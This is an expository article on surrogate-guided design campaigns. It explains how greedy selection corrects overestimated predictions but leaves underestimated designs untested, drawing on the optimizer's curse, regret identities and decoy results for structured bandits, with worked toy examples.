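# Asymmetric error correction when an optimizer chooses its own training data

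## What happens when a model chooses the designs it will be retrained on?

Machine-learning-guided design is a way to search for a good molecule, material, machine part or program when testing each possibility is slow or expensive. Researchers fit a model to existing measurements, use it to predict how well untested possibilities would perform, and test those with the best predictions. They add the results to the data, fit the model again and repeat. Chemists use this method to look for drugs, and engineers use it to design electronic components and scientific instruments.

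In such a search, the model's predictions determine what data the next version learns from. They also determine which of the model's mistakes are discovered, since a wrong prediction about an untested design stays hidden. If mistakes in one direction are easier to discover than mistakes in the other, error correction is asymmetric, and a search can run for many rounds without testing a very good design.

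### One round of a campaign

A design is a candidate that someone could build and test. Its true value is how good it is on the objective, which only an expensive measurement can show. A surrogate is a cheap model, fitted to past measurements, that predicts the true value of untested designs. A campaign is a series of rounds, and each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The team fits the surrogate to every measurement made so far.
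2. The surrogate predicts the value of each untested candidate, and a formula turns the predictions into scores.
3. The team chooses the candidates with the highest scores.
4. The team measures them.
5. The new measurements join the data set, and the next round begins.

*ALF* (Surana, Hawkins-Hooker and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for running such campaigns, divides the same loop into four steps, treating choosing and measuring as one. The formula in step 2 is called the acquisition rule. The simplest rule is greedy selection, in which the team always tests the designs with the highest predicted values. Other rules give higher scores to designs the surrogate is uncertain about.

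*Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* (Gusev, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) used this loop to search for molecules that bind to LRRK2, a protein implicated in Parkinson's disease. The team started with a catalogue of 5.5 billion purchasable compounds and two known weak binders. Filters on chemical structure and on computed fit to the protein left about 25,000 candidates. Each measurement in the loop was a compute-intensive physics simulation of how tightly a molecule binds. The team first simulated a starting set, mostly close relatives of the two known binders, and trained a surrogate on the results to predict binding strength from chemical structure. In each of seven further rounds, the team used the surrogate's predictions to pick the next molecules to simulate, then retrained it with the new results. It simulated about 670 molecules in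 all.

The team then selected 75 molecules for laboratory testing, 70 of them solely because they had the best simulated values. It obtained and tested 35, and eight bound to the protein. Seven of those eight came from the surrogate-guided rounds, although the starting set made up nearly half of the simulated molecules. This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small for a statistical conclusion about the selection method.

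The case also shows that the "true value" depends on which check a campaign treats as final. The surrogate learned from simulations, so retraining could make its predictions match the simulations better without bringing them closer to laboratory measurements. For the eight confirmed binders, the simulated binding energies differed from the measured ones by an average of 2.69 kilocalories per mole, while the measured energies spanned only about 1.5.

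### Two kinds of error, and what they cost

Higher values are better here (for minimization, the signs flip). A false high is a design whose predicted value is well above its true value, and a false low is one whose predicted value is well below it. The incumbent is the best design the campaign has measured so far. Regret is the true value of the best available design minus that of the chosen design.

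Four invented designs are enough to show how these fit together:

| Design | True value | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| C | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The model's errors average zero, but greedy selection picks B, the worst of the four designs, which the model overestimates. It passes over C, the best, which the model underestimates. The regret is C's true value minus B's, or 9 − 4 = 5.

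Both errors contribute to that figure. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, set out a standard identity that separates them. Call the truly best design "best" and the design with the highest prediction "pick", and write f for the true value and f̂ for the prediction. Then

f(best) − f(pick) = [f(best) − f̂(best)] + [f̂(best) − f̂(pick)] + [f̂(pick) − f(pick)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no design has a higher prediction than the chosen one. Regret is therefore at most the underprediction of the best design plus the overprediction of the chosen design. In the example, the brackets are 3, −2 and 4, which sum to 5. A team could remove every false high from its surrogate and still face regret if the best design remained a false low.

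Researchers cannot compute regret while a campaign is running. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) points out that in drug screening, the best value in a library is known only after someone has computed the binding strength of every molecule in it, which is the work the surrogate was meant to avoid. Researchers can measure regret on test problems where they already have all the answers, but in a real campaign they see little beyond the incumbent.

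### Why overrated designs collect at the top

Each prediction is a design's true value plus an error. Ranking designs by prediction therefore ranks them partly by true value and partly by error, so designs with large positive errors are overrepresented at the top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the selection favors overestimates.

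Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options of exactly equal value, each with an independent estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the gap at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The curse is therefore worst among candidates of similar quality, and a large chemical library is likely to contain many of them.

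The expected overprediction of the winner also grows with the number of candidates. Ma and Zhao call this growth a "selection tax" and bound it. Suppose the prediction errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then the expected overprediction of the winner among N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N), regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

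The proof bounds the winner's overprediction by M, the largest of zero and the N errors in the pool. For any λ > 0, e^(λM) is at most the sum of the corresponding N + 1 exponentials, and the sub-Gaussian condition bounds the mean of each by e^(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms bounds the expected value of M by ln(N + 1)/λ + λσ²/2. Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), which is at most 2σ√(ln N) when N ≥ 2.

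For independent normal errors the expected maximum is also easy to compute directly. In units of σ:

| Candidates screened | Expected largest error | σ√(2 ln(N + 1)) | 2σ√(ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

If 1,000 designs are all equally good, the winner's prediction will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. This overprediction grows slowly with the number of designs, N, but no proof can rule the growth out, because Ma and Zhao show that it is proportional to √(ln N) when the designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

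The same thing seems to have happened with two molecules in the LRRK2 campaign, with the simulation in place of the surrogate. They came from the last two rounds and had much better simulated binding energies than the rest, but one was the weakest of the eight confirmed binders. Excluding the two molecules lowers the simulation's average error on the confirmed binders from 2.69 to 1.66 kilocalories per mole.

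The bound is an upper limit, and how close a particular surrogate comes to it depends on where its errors fall. Ma and Zhao used the same form of linear regression to train two surrogates to predict how well different settings of a classifier would perform. Both overpredicted about a quarter of randomly drawn settings by more than a set tolerance. When the team selected the setting each surrogate scored highest from pools of 1,000, the selected setting was overpredicted every time for one surrogate and never for the other. High overall accuracy doesn't give much protection either. Suppose half of 1,000 designs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a surrogate predicts every value exactly except for one worthless design, which it puts at 1.1. Its predictions account for more than 99% of the variation in true value, but greedy selection picks the worthless design.

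Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull extreme values back towards what was plausible beforehand. This gives a more realistic forecast of how the winner will perform. But it often leaves the choice unchanged, because estimates that are equally noisy and start from the same prior expectation shrink in proportion and keep their order. Someone still has to test the top designs to find out which are false highs.

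### Choosing once and choosing repeatedly

In some design projects, the team cannot test new designs. It fits a surrogate to a fixed data set, optimizes against the surrogate, and hands over the result. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "zero-round" version of the campaign loop. A typical method starts from a known design and changes it step by step to raise the prediction. Nothing in the procedure keeps the design within the region that the data cover. Outside that region the surrogate's errors can be large, and the optimizer then moves towards designs whose predicted values are too high.

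*HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing tiny inductors on chips, calls the result "optimization illusion". The surrogate is accurate on held-out data, and the optimizer finds a design that the surrogate predicts will meet the target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that the design misses the target by a wide margin. The held-out data come from the same region as the training data, so accuracy on them is poor evidence of accuracy where the optimizer ends up.

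Staying close to the training data is the obvious precaution, but it limits what an optimizer can find. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) observe in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* that design problems would be easy if the solutions lay among the training data, but design, unlike ordinary prediction, looks for them in regions that the data represent badly. The surrogate's uncertainty estimates also become unreliable in those regions. In *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) argue that researchers who trust a model too far will probably produce useless designs, but that they cannot find anything new without extrapolating.

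Repeated measurement can correct a surrogate's errors. If an optimizer exploits those errors, the designs it favours are a good guide to where they are. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this "corrective feedback". A learner that acts on its current predictions chooses options whose values it overestimates, observes their actual values, and so collects the data that will lower its predictions. They make this argument for models that learn from measured outcomes, as surrogates do. Much of their paper shows that corrective feedback can fail for Q-learning, which trains partly on its own earlier estimates.

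Good experimental evidence supports retraining a model on the designs it chooses. In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) built 40 artificial design problems with known answers and compared several rules for choosing 32 extra measurements on each. One rule, Peak, is greedy selection, which repeatedly measures the design with the highest prediction and then updates the surrogate. They scored each surrogate by the regret of its top design, as a fraction of the range of true values. Peak cut that regret by 0.39 on average, against 0.05 for the same number of random measurements. Average prediction error over the whole space hardly changed under either rule, so the benefit came from correcting the few predictions that had determined the optimizer's choices. Feng and colleagues note as a limitation that Peak removes false maxima one at a time, because it needs a measurement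 at each.

Engineering examples suggest the same. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), the team trained the first surrogate on a million random detector layouts. In each round, they used the surrogate to optimize a million new layouts, checked these with a physics simulator, and retrained on the old and new data together. The designs improved from round to round, which the paper calls "a virtuous cycle of self-improvement".

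In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) measured the correction more directly, on power modules of the kind used in electric vehicles. The aim was to reduce several quantities at once, including the stress in a ceramic layer. The optimizers chose designs at the edges of the design space, where the surrogate's stress predictions were up to 26% too favourable. Two rounds of simulating the chosen designs and retraining the surrogate reduced that error to 1–10%.

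Repetition does not fully remove the one-shot problem. Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that even an iterative campaign stops collecting data when the money runs out, and any further choice then relies on a fixed data set. But by then the surrogate has been checked against measurements where its predictions were highest, which doesn't happen in a one-shot project.

All of this evidence concerns designs that somebody tested. Yeh's campaign made the surrogate much more accurate about its own favourites, and yet none of the designs that Yeh confirmed had lower ceramic stress than the best of the 60 in the original database. Perhaps the database already held a design close to the best possible. Perhaps a better one lay where the surrogate predicted high stress and the optimizers had no reason to go. (Yeh also warns that the stress figures are only indicative, because they depend on how finely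 the simulation divides up the part.)

In a textbook example from *Chapter 7 Optimization*, the statistician Robert Gramacy runs the greedy loop on a standard two-variable test function, measuring and refitting at every step. Across 100 runs that differed only in their 12 random starting points, the searches settled in what look like three or four different local optima. Many runs missed the best answer even though each had retrained on every result it obtained. This is partly because each search for the next design began at the best design found so far, so distant designs could go unmeasured even when their predictions were good. Measuring the designs with the highest predictions corrects false highs, but the example gives some reason to doubt that it also corrects false lows, whose predictions make them less likely to be measured.

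## Why does testing the predicted best expose overestimates and leave underestimates?

People go back to restaurants they like and avoid those where they had a bad meal. The next visit will show if the good meal was a fluke, but people who stay away never find out if the bad meal was one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter that uses this example, concludes that people are less likely to correct an underestimate than an overestimate. Denrell and March (2001) named the effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

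A team that always tests the designs with the highest predictions is in much the same position as the diner, though how closely depends on when the team tests a design and what the test changes.

### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The team tests a design only if its predicted value is higher than the incumbent's value.
2. Testing a design corrects the surrogate's prediction for that design.
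3. The prediction for an untested design changes only if the surrogate generalises to it from the designs the team has tested.

A candidate whose value is overestimated has a good chance of being the predicted best. The team then tests it and corrects the error. Kumar and colleagues describe this corrective feedback, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting.

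The team may never test a design whose prediction is falsely low, because the low prediction keeps the design from being chosen. Only generalisation from tests of other designs can then correct the error. For simplicity, suppose for now that there is no generalisation, so each test corrects only the prediction for the design tested.

Premise 1 combines greedy selection with a stopping rule. The team stops once the surrogate predicts that no untested design will beat the incumbent. A team with money left could keep testing down the list and would eventually reach every false low. This is practical for six designs, but not for a campaign like the LRRK2 one, which simulated only a small fraction of its candidates.

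The rule can be stricter still when a team must hand in a final design. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wing designs, states that an untested design is the better choice on average only if its chance of working, multiplied by its expected score if it works, exceeds the best score already achieved. Suppose an untested wing has a 70% chance of working and an expected score of 100 if it does. It is worth 70 on average, so a tested wing with a score of 75 is the better choice. The benchmark's baseline search methods never submit an untested design once they have one that works.

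Premise 2 is strictly true only if measurements are exact and the surrogate can reproduce them. Some simulators nearly meet the first condition. In *WingBench*, repeated evaluations of the same wing agreed in 800 of 809 cases. Laboratory measurements are usually noisier, and a later section covers how this changes the argument. The second condition can fail if the surrogate is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The team can avoid this problem by using the measured value instead of the prediction for every design it has tested.

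### A campaign with six designs

Suppose a team has six designs to choose from and tests one per round. The team does not know the designs' true values at the start.

| Design | True value | Predicted value | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | +3 | Tested in round 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | +1 | Tested in round 2 |
| C | 4 | 6.5 | +2.5 | Tested in round 3 |
| D | 9 | 4 | −5 | Never tested |
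| E | 3 | 5 | +2 | Never tested |
| F | 7 | 6.2 | −0.8 | Tested in round 4 |

The team tests A first, because it has the highest prediction, and measures 5. B's prediction of 7 is higher than 5, so the team tests B and measures 6. C's prediction of 6.5 is higher than 6, so the team tests C, but measures only 4. F's prediction of 6.2 is also higher than 6, so the team tests F and measures 7. The remaining predictions, 5 for E and 4 for D, are both below 7, so the team stops and chooses F. It never tests D, which is worth 9, so its regret is 2.

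Three of the four tests exposed overestimates, as expected. The prediction for F was too low, and the team corrected it in the same way. A measurement corrects a prediction whether it is too high or too low, so the asymmetry comes entirely from which designs the team chooses to measure. F's prediction, although too low, was still high enough for the team to choose it.

By contrast, E's prediction is too high by 2 and stays too high, because even the inflated figure does not beat the incumbent. This does no harm, since E is the worst design of the six.

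Small changes in the predictions can change the outcome. If the surrogate had predicted 5.9 for F, the team would have stopped at B after three tests, with a regret of 3. If it had predicted 6.3 for D, the team would have tested D before F and found it, even though the prediction would still have been 2.7 too low. If it had predicted 6.1, D would have come after F. The team would have measured F at 7, seen that D's prediction no longer beat the incumbent, and stopped. Without F in the library, the team would have gone on to test D. Finding a good candidate can therefore keep the team from finding a better one, because it raises the value that the remaining predictions have to beat.

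### Where the remaining regret comes from

When a campaign stops, the errors that still matter are the underestimate of the best design and the overestimate of the pick. By the regret identity in the previous section, regret equals the sum of these two errors minus the pick's predicted lead over the best design. The lead is never negative, so regret is at most their sum.

Ma and Zhao list the identity as a known result and credit it partly to *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), which proves a more general version for sequences of decisions. That paper studies choices made from a fixed data set, with no further measurements possible. In this setting, the optimizer's curse makes the pick's overestimate harder to control than the best option's underestimate, especially when some options have few measurements. Which option is best does not depend on the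 data, so its underestimate averages zero if the estimates are unbiased.

Repeated testing reverses which of the two terms matters more. The next table applies the identity to the design with the highest prediction in each round of the six-design campaign, then to the final choice.

| Stage | Pick | Underestimate of D | Pick's predicted lead over D | Overestimate of the pick | Regret of the pick |
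|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Round 2 | B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 3 | C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Round 4 | F | 5 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| After stopping | F | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

When the campaign stops, the pick is the incumbent, which the team has measured exactly, so its overestimate is zero. The remaining regret comes entirely from the underestimate of the best design and cannot exceed it. In the example, the bound is 5 and the actual regret is 2, because F's corrected prediction is 3 higher than D's. The underestimate of D is the same in every row because no test in the campaign changed it.

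When a campaign stops with a worse design and leaves the best one untested, the surrogate must have predicted that the best design was no better than the incumbent. It therefore underestimated the best design by at least the regret. This holds even if the underestimate averages zero over all the surrogates the team might have fitted, because that average also includes campaigns that ended differently.

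In one experiment, Ma and Zhao trained a surrogate on only the worse half of the settings for a machine-learning model, then used it to look for better ones. When they accepted its choice without testing it, the predicted score was 0.43 but the actual score was 0.34. When they tested its proposals and recommended only settings they had measured, the recommendations no longer depended on inflated predictions. But these recommendations were worse than those from random search for most of the experiment, and overtook them only after about 320 of the 340 measurements.

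### Which errors survive

The same reasoning applies to every untested design. Let v be the incumbent's value when the team stops. Every untested design must have a predicted value of at most v, or the team would have tested it. Two cases follow:

- If the prediction is exactly right or too high, the design's true value is also at most v, and the team loses nothing by leaving it untested.
- If the prediction is too low, the true value may be above v. In that case the surrogate has underestimated the design by at least the amount by which it beats the incumbent.

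So the remaining errors are in untested designs predicted no higher than the incumbent, and they can go in either direction. Only the underestimates can add to the team's final regret, and only when the design's true value is above v. If the surrogate underestimates no design by more than 1, for example, the final regret is at most 1, however badly the surrogate overestimates other designs. Overestimates lead the team to run extra tests.

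Errors matter here only if they change how the designs are ranked. E's prediction is too high but still correctly ranks E below F, while D's prediction wrongly ranks D below F. Ma and Zhao prove a general result of this kind for a surrogate that picks from a pool without further testing. Its picks are within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if it never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than ε.

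Greedy selection can correct some underestimates. Suppose a learner tries alternatives with positive estimates and avoids those with negative ones. If it estimates an alternative worth 5 at 2, it will try the alternative and discover the error. It will also leave some overestimates uncorrected, because it will avoid an alternative worth −5 that it estimates at −2. In the abstract of *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) comes close to saying that such learners never correct underestimates, writing that they "fail to correct errors of underestimation". The paper's introduction more accurately describes these errors as "unlikely to be corrected".

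The probability of missing a better design depends on how good that design is. Suppose the incumbent's value is fixed and the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The team then misses a better design only if the surrogate underestimates it by at least the difference between its true value and the incumbent's.

| True value compared with the incumbent | Chance that the team tests the design |
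|---|---|
| 2σ better | 98% |
| 1σ better | 84% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 1σ worse | 16% |
| 2σ worse | 2% |

Among designs exactly as good as the incumbent, the team tests all those the surrogate overestimates and none of those it underestimates, but a design that is 2σ better is usually tested even when the surrogate somewhat underestimates it. However, σ may not be small everywhere. In *WingBench*, for example, the error variance is greatest away from the surrogate's training data. If σ were three times as large there, an equally good design would be only two-thirds of a standard deviation better than the incumbent, and the team would miss it about a quarter of the time.

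Theorists have proved closely related results for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. In the simplest bandit problems, a result for one option gives no information about the others, which matches the assumption that each test corrects only its own design. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) covers options that either succeed or fail at each try. The learner tries every option once, then always chooses the one with the best success rate so far. If exactly one option succeeds on its first try, the learner stays with it permanently, because its success rate can fall but always remains above zero, while every other option's rate is zero. If several succeed, the learner never returns to any that failed.

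For example, suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. The better option has a 40% chance of failing on its first try, and the worse one has a 40% chance of succeeding on its first try. Both happen 16% of the time, and the learner then stays with the worse option for good. More time does not help, because the learner never tries the better option again.

Greedy selection does much better when the best option's estimate is exact. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) starts with a simplified case in which a single observation gives the best option's true mean. The other options have noisy estimates, and some of them look better than the best at first. The procedure keeps sampling whichever option looks best, so it samples each of these until its estimate falls below the best option's mean, and then never samples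 it again. Some inferior options may be left with estimates that are much too low, but this doesn't affect the choice. The procedure selects the best option if the budget lasts until every inferior option's estimate is below that mean. Together, the two results show that the main risk to greedy selection is an early underestimate of the best option.

### Why the surrogate looks accurate

A team usually checks its surrogate by comparing predictions with measurements, but it has measurements only for the designs it chose to test. In the six-design campaign, the retrained surrogate matches all of those measurements exactly after each round, and the incumbent's value rises from 5 to 6 and then to 7. The average size of the error over all six designs, which the team cannot see, also falls from 2.4 to 1.2. Although these results are all good, the team could not tell from them that D's prediction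 is still wrong by 5.

A stricter check compares each prediction with its measurement before retraining. The four errors are +3, +1, +2.5 and −0.8, so the predictions were on average 1.4 too high. The team would probably conclude that its surrogate overestimates. On average it does for the tested designs, but the two untested predictions are on average 1.5 too low. If the team lowered every remaining prediction by 1.4, the prediction for D would fall from 4 to 2.6, further from the true value of 9. Holding back some measured designs as a test set has the same weakness, because the team chose those designs too.

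Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their artificial tasks by measuring the surrogate's overall fit on a hidden sample of designs from across the whole space. A campaign that tests only the designs predicted to be best doesn't produce a sample like this.

Two further experiments by Ma and Zhao suggest that the direction of the errors matters a lot. In the first, they took perfect predictions and deliberately overestimated some of the designs. They then corrected predictions one at a time until the surrogate's selections met a set standard of reliability. This took between 50 and 530 corrections when they started with the highest predictions. When they corrected designs at random, they had not met the standard in any of the cases after 6,400 corrections. Every error was an overestimate, so this is the most favourable case possible for testing the predicted best.

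In the second experiment, they trained surrogates from scratch on artificial problems with 12,000 candidates and counted the measurements needed before the selections met a similar standard. The errors could now go in either direction, and the surrogate had to rank the top designs correctly against rivals from other regions. On the hard version of the problem, greedy selection, which measures the designs with the highest predictions, needed 1,800 measurements, while uniform random sampling needed 600. On an easier problem with several peaks, the greedy surrogates' reliability dropped on two occasions as measurements accumulated. Some runs had settled on a deceptive region and kept measuring it, so the surrogate gained no information about the region that held the best designs.

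Ma and Zhao summarize this as "exploitation never purchases refutation". But the standard in that experiment is demanding, and a team that wants one good design may not need a surrogate that meets it. In their tests on tuning a machine-learning model, a surrogate trained on a representative sample led to a sufficiently good setting after 94 measurements, compared with 204 for random search.

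## When does measuring one design correct predictions about others?

The argument so far assumed that testing a design corrects only the prediction for that design. Real surrogates generalise from tested designs to untested ones, which is why teams use them. In the LRRK2 campaign, for example, simulating one molecule could change the surrogate's predictions for thousands of others. Testing a highly rated design might therefore raise the prediction for a neglected one, and the team would find it without choosing to explore.

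Generalising from one design's measurement can correct a false low in another, but it can also make the false low worse. In the six-design campaign, F measured 0.8 above its prediction. If the surrogate had raised its prediction for D by the same amount, that prediction would have gone from 4 to 4.8, still well short of the incumbent's 7. The three earlier tests came out below their predictions, so a surrogate that generalised from them would probably have lowered its prediction for D. Whether tests of top-rated designs help depends on what they imply about the other designs, which depends on what the team already knows about how the designs' values are related.

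### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when greedy selection succeeds in this setting. In its version of the bandit problem, the learner starts with a list of models that each give a value for every design, and knows that one of them is true but not which. After each measurement, the learner finds the model that best fits all the measurements so far, by least squares, then tests the design that this model ranks first. This is greedy selection with a surrogate that generalises, because measuring one design can rule out models that disagree about many others.

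The answer rests on two definitions:

- A problem is self-identifiable if, for every design except the best, learning its true value would be enough to prove that it is not the best.
- A decoy is a wrong model on the list that ranks an inferior design first and gives exactly the right value for that design.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If the true value of an inferior design is not enough to show that it is inferior, then the list contains a decoy, a model that predicts that value correctly and still ranks the design first.

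Suppose there are only two designs, and the list contains these two models:

| Model | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Decoy | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If a team believes the decoy model, it tests A and measures about 0.5, as expected. The true model also predicts 0.5 for A, so no number of measurements of A can distinguish the two models. Measuring B would distinguish them, but the decoy predicts only 0.2 for B, so the team has no reason to try it.

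Now suppose the team knows that the two values sum to 1.3. This rules out the decoy, whose values sum to 0.7. One accurate measurement of A then corrects the prediction for B, because if A is worth 0.5, B must be worth 0.8.

A decoy always makes the best design a false low. Write f* for the true model, a* for the best design and d for the design that the decoy ranks first. Then

f_decoy(a*) < f_decoy(d) = f*(d) < f*(a*).

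The underestimate is larger than the regret of choosing d, and generalisation from the tested design cannot correct it.

A team can also rule out decoys if it knows how good the best design is, even without knowing which one it is. If the team knows that one of the two designs is worth 0.8 and measures A at 0.5, it can conclude that B is better. Few teams know the best design's value in advance.

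### What the theorem guarantees

Slivkins and colleagues judge a learner by its total regret over all rounds. They count it as failing if this total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which happens when the learner settles on an inferior design, and as succeeding if the total grows more slowly.

Let K be the number of designs, T₀ the number of initial measurements, and Γ the smallest non-zero difference between the true model and any other model on the list, for any design. The theorem has two parts:

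- If the problem is self-identifiable, the expected total regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), whatever the initial data. The O hides a constant factor.
- If the problem has a decoy and the learner starts with one measurement of each design, there is a positive probability that it tests the decoy's top design in every later round, for ever. This probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ_d²)), where Γ_d is the same smallest difference calculated for the decoy.

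The proof of success considers an inferior design that the learner has already tested roughly K log t/Γ² times. With high probability, the average of those measurements is within Γ/2 of the design's true value. Any model that assigns the design a different value is wrong by at least Γ, so it differs from the average by at least Γ/2. Over that many measurements, its squared error exceeds the total squared error of the true model. The best-fitting model must therefore assign the design its true value. Self-identifiability means that every model that does so ranks some other design higher, so the learner doesn't choose the inferior design again.

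The proof of failure relies on two unlucky events. First, the initial measurement of every design except d lands close to the decoy's value for that design. Second, in every later round, the running average for d stays close to its true value, which is also the decoy's value for d. These events involve different measurements, so they are independent, and each has a positive probability. When both happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other model, and the learner tests d. That test adds no data on the other designs, so the misleading initial measurements go uncorrected and the decoy still fits best in the next round.

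In the two-design example, both models agree about A, so the choice between them depends only on the one initial measurement of B. If that measurement is below 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, the learner adopts the decoy and loses 0.3 in every round from then on. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, as Slivkins and colleagues assume, this happens in 38% of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it happens in about one run in 740.

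More initial data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With noise of standard deviation 1 and ten initial measurements of B, the learner still adopts the decoy 17% of the time. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves, for options whose values are unrelated, that for any fixed amount of initial exploration there is a problem on which greedy selection afterwards has total regret that grows in proportion to time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of failure as typical of such problems.

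Slivkins and colleagues show that almost any sensible learner would succeed under self-identifiability, so greedy selection's success there is unremarkable. The learner only has to avoid designs whose values it has already determined and found to be inferior.

### How far the theorem applies to a campaign

The theorem describes long-run behavior, and its bounds are of little use for a short campaign. For the LRRK2 campaign's 25,000 candidates, with values from 0 to 1 and a Γ of 0.1, (K/Γ)² would be about 60 billion, even before the logarithm and the constant factor, while the team ran about 670 simulations. The lower bound on the probability of failure is also loose. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, it gives about 0.4% for the two-design example with a noise level of 1, but the actual probability is 38%.

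A risk of permanent failure may not matter much over a few rounds. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* points out that greedy selection has large regret only in runs that settle on an inferior option, while a rule that explores incurs regret from exploration in every run.

In one way, the theorem assumes better conditions for greedy selection than a real campaign would provide. Its failure result assumes one measurement of every design, including the best, so the learner fails only if the noise is misleading. A campaign usually starts with measurements of a small fraction of its candidates. If nobody has measured B, nothing in the data favours the truth over the decoy, and the team can go wrong even without misleading noise.

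The theorem is harsher in another way, because its learner may test the same design repeatedly. A team with exact measurements would stop or test the next design in its ranking. If there were only two designs, testing the second would immediately expose the decoy. In a large library, the next designs may be closely related to the first, and their measurements may fit the decoy almost as well.

The full result also requires a finite list of models that includes the true one. Most surrogates can take infinitely many forms, and Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result for these. Greedy selection succeeds if knowing an inferior design's value to within some margin ε is enough to prove it inferior. It fails with positive probability if there is a decoy for which every function within distance ε is also on the list. Some problems meet neither condition. The partial result also still requires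 a finite number of designs.

In the proof for infinite lists, the best-fitting model may change after every measurement while the design it ranks first stays the same. In practice, a team could retrain its surrogate each round and see its predictions change, yet remain stuck on the same design.

### Which surrogates leave room for decoys

Slivkins and colleagues check several common types of model, rounding values to a grid to keep the lists finite. They find decoys for almost every problem in which the model is linear, polynomial or Lipschitz. In a Lipschitz model, similar designs have similar values, with a known limit on how fast the value can change. The exceptions to the finding are mostly problems near the edge of the allowed range.

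The linear case is the most surprising, since a linear model generalises from a few measurements to every design. Suppose a manufacturing process has two settings, temperature and pressure, each of which can be high or low. Their effects add. Changing the temperature from low to high adds 1.2 to the value, and changing the pressure from low to high adds 0.4. The decoy gets both effects wrong:

| Temperature | Pressure | True value | Decoy's prediction |
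|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.8 | 0 |
| High | Low | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low | High | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Low | Low | −0.8 | 0 |

The decoy ranks the design with high temperature and low pressure first, and every measurement of that design matches its prediction. A single accurate test of the worst design, with both settings low, would show that the decoy is wrong, because the team would measure −0.8 instead of the predicted 0. Combined with the 0.4 the team already had, this result would determine both effects and show that the best design has both settings high. The surrogate could generalise correctly from this measurement, but the greedy team never takes it.

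In this example, the decoy's false low and false high come from the same mistake. Its prediction is 0.8 too low for the design with both settings high and 0.8 too high for the design with both settings low. Correcting the false high would also correct the false low, but the team doesn't test the design with both settings low because even its overestimated prediction isn't high enough.

Lipschitz models allow even more decoys. For any inferior design with a value above zero, there is a decoy that peaks at that design and falls in every direction as steeply as the Lipschitz bound allows. Measuring the design confirms the height of the peak but barely constrains the values of distant designs. This may be the most relevant case for design campaigns, because many surrogates for molecules and materials also assume that similar designs have similar values.

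For quadratic models, the decoy is the true curve shifted sideways and lowered until its peak touches the true curve. In the proof, the shift is only one grid step, so the regret can be tiny. If the true curve is 0.9 − (x − 0.6)² and the grid step is 0.1, a decoy with its peak at 0.5 leads to a regret of 0.01 per round. A larger shift also works. A decoy that peaks at 0.2, where the true curve's height is 0.74, leads to a regret of 0.16 per round. Slivkins and colleagues count both as failures, so "fails for almost every problem" does not mean that the regret is usually large.

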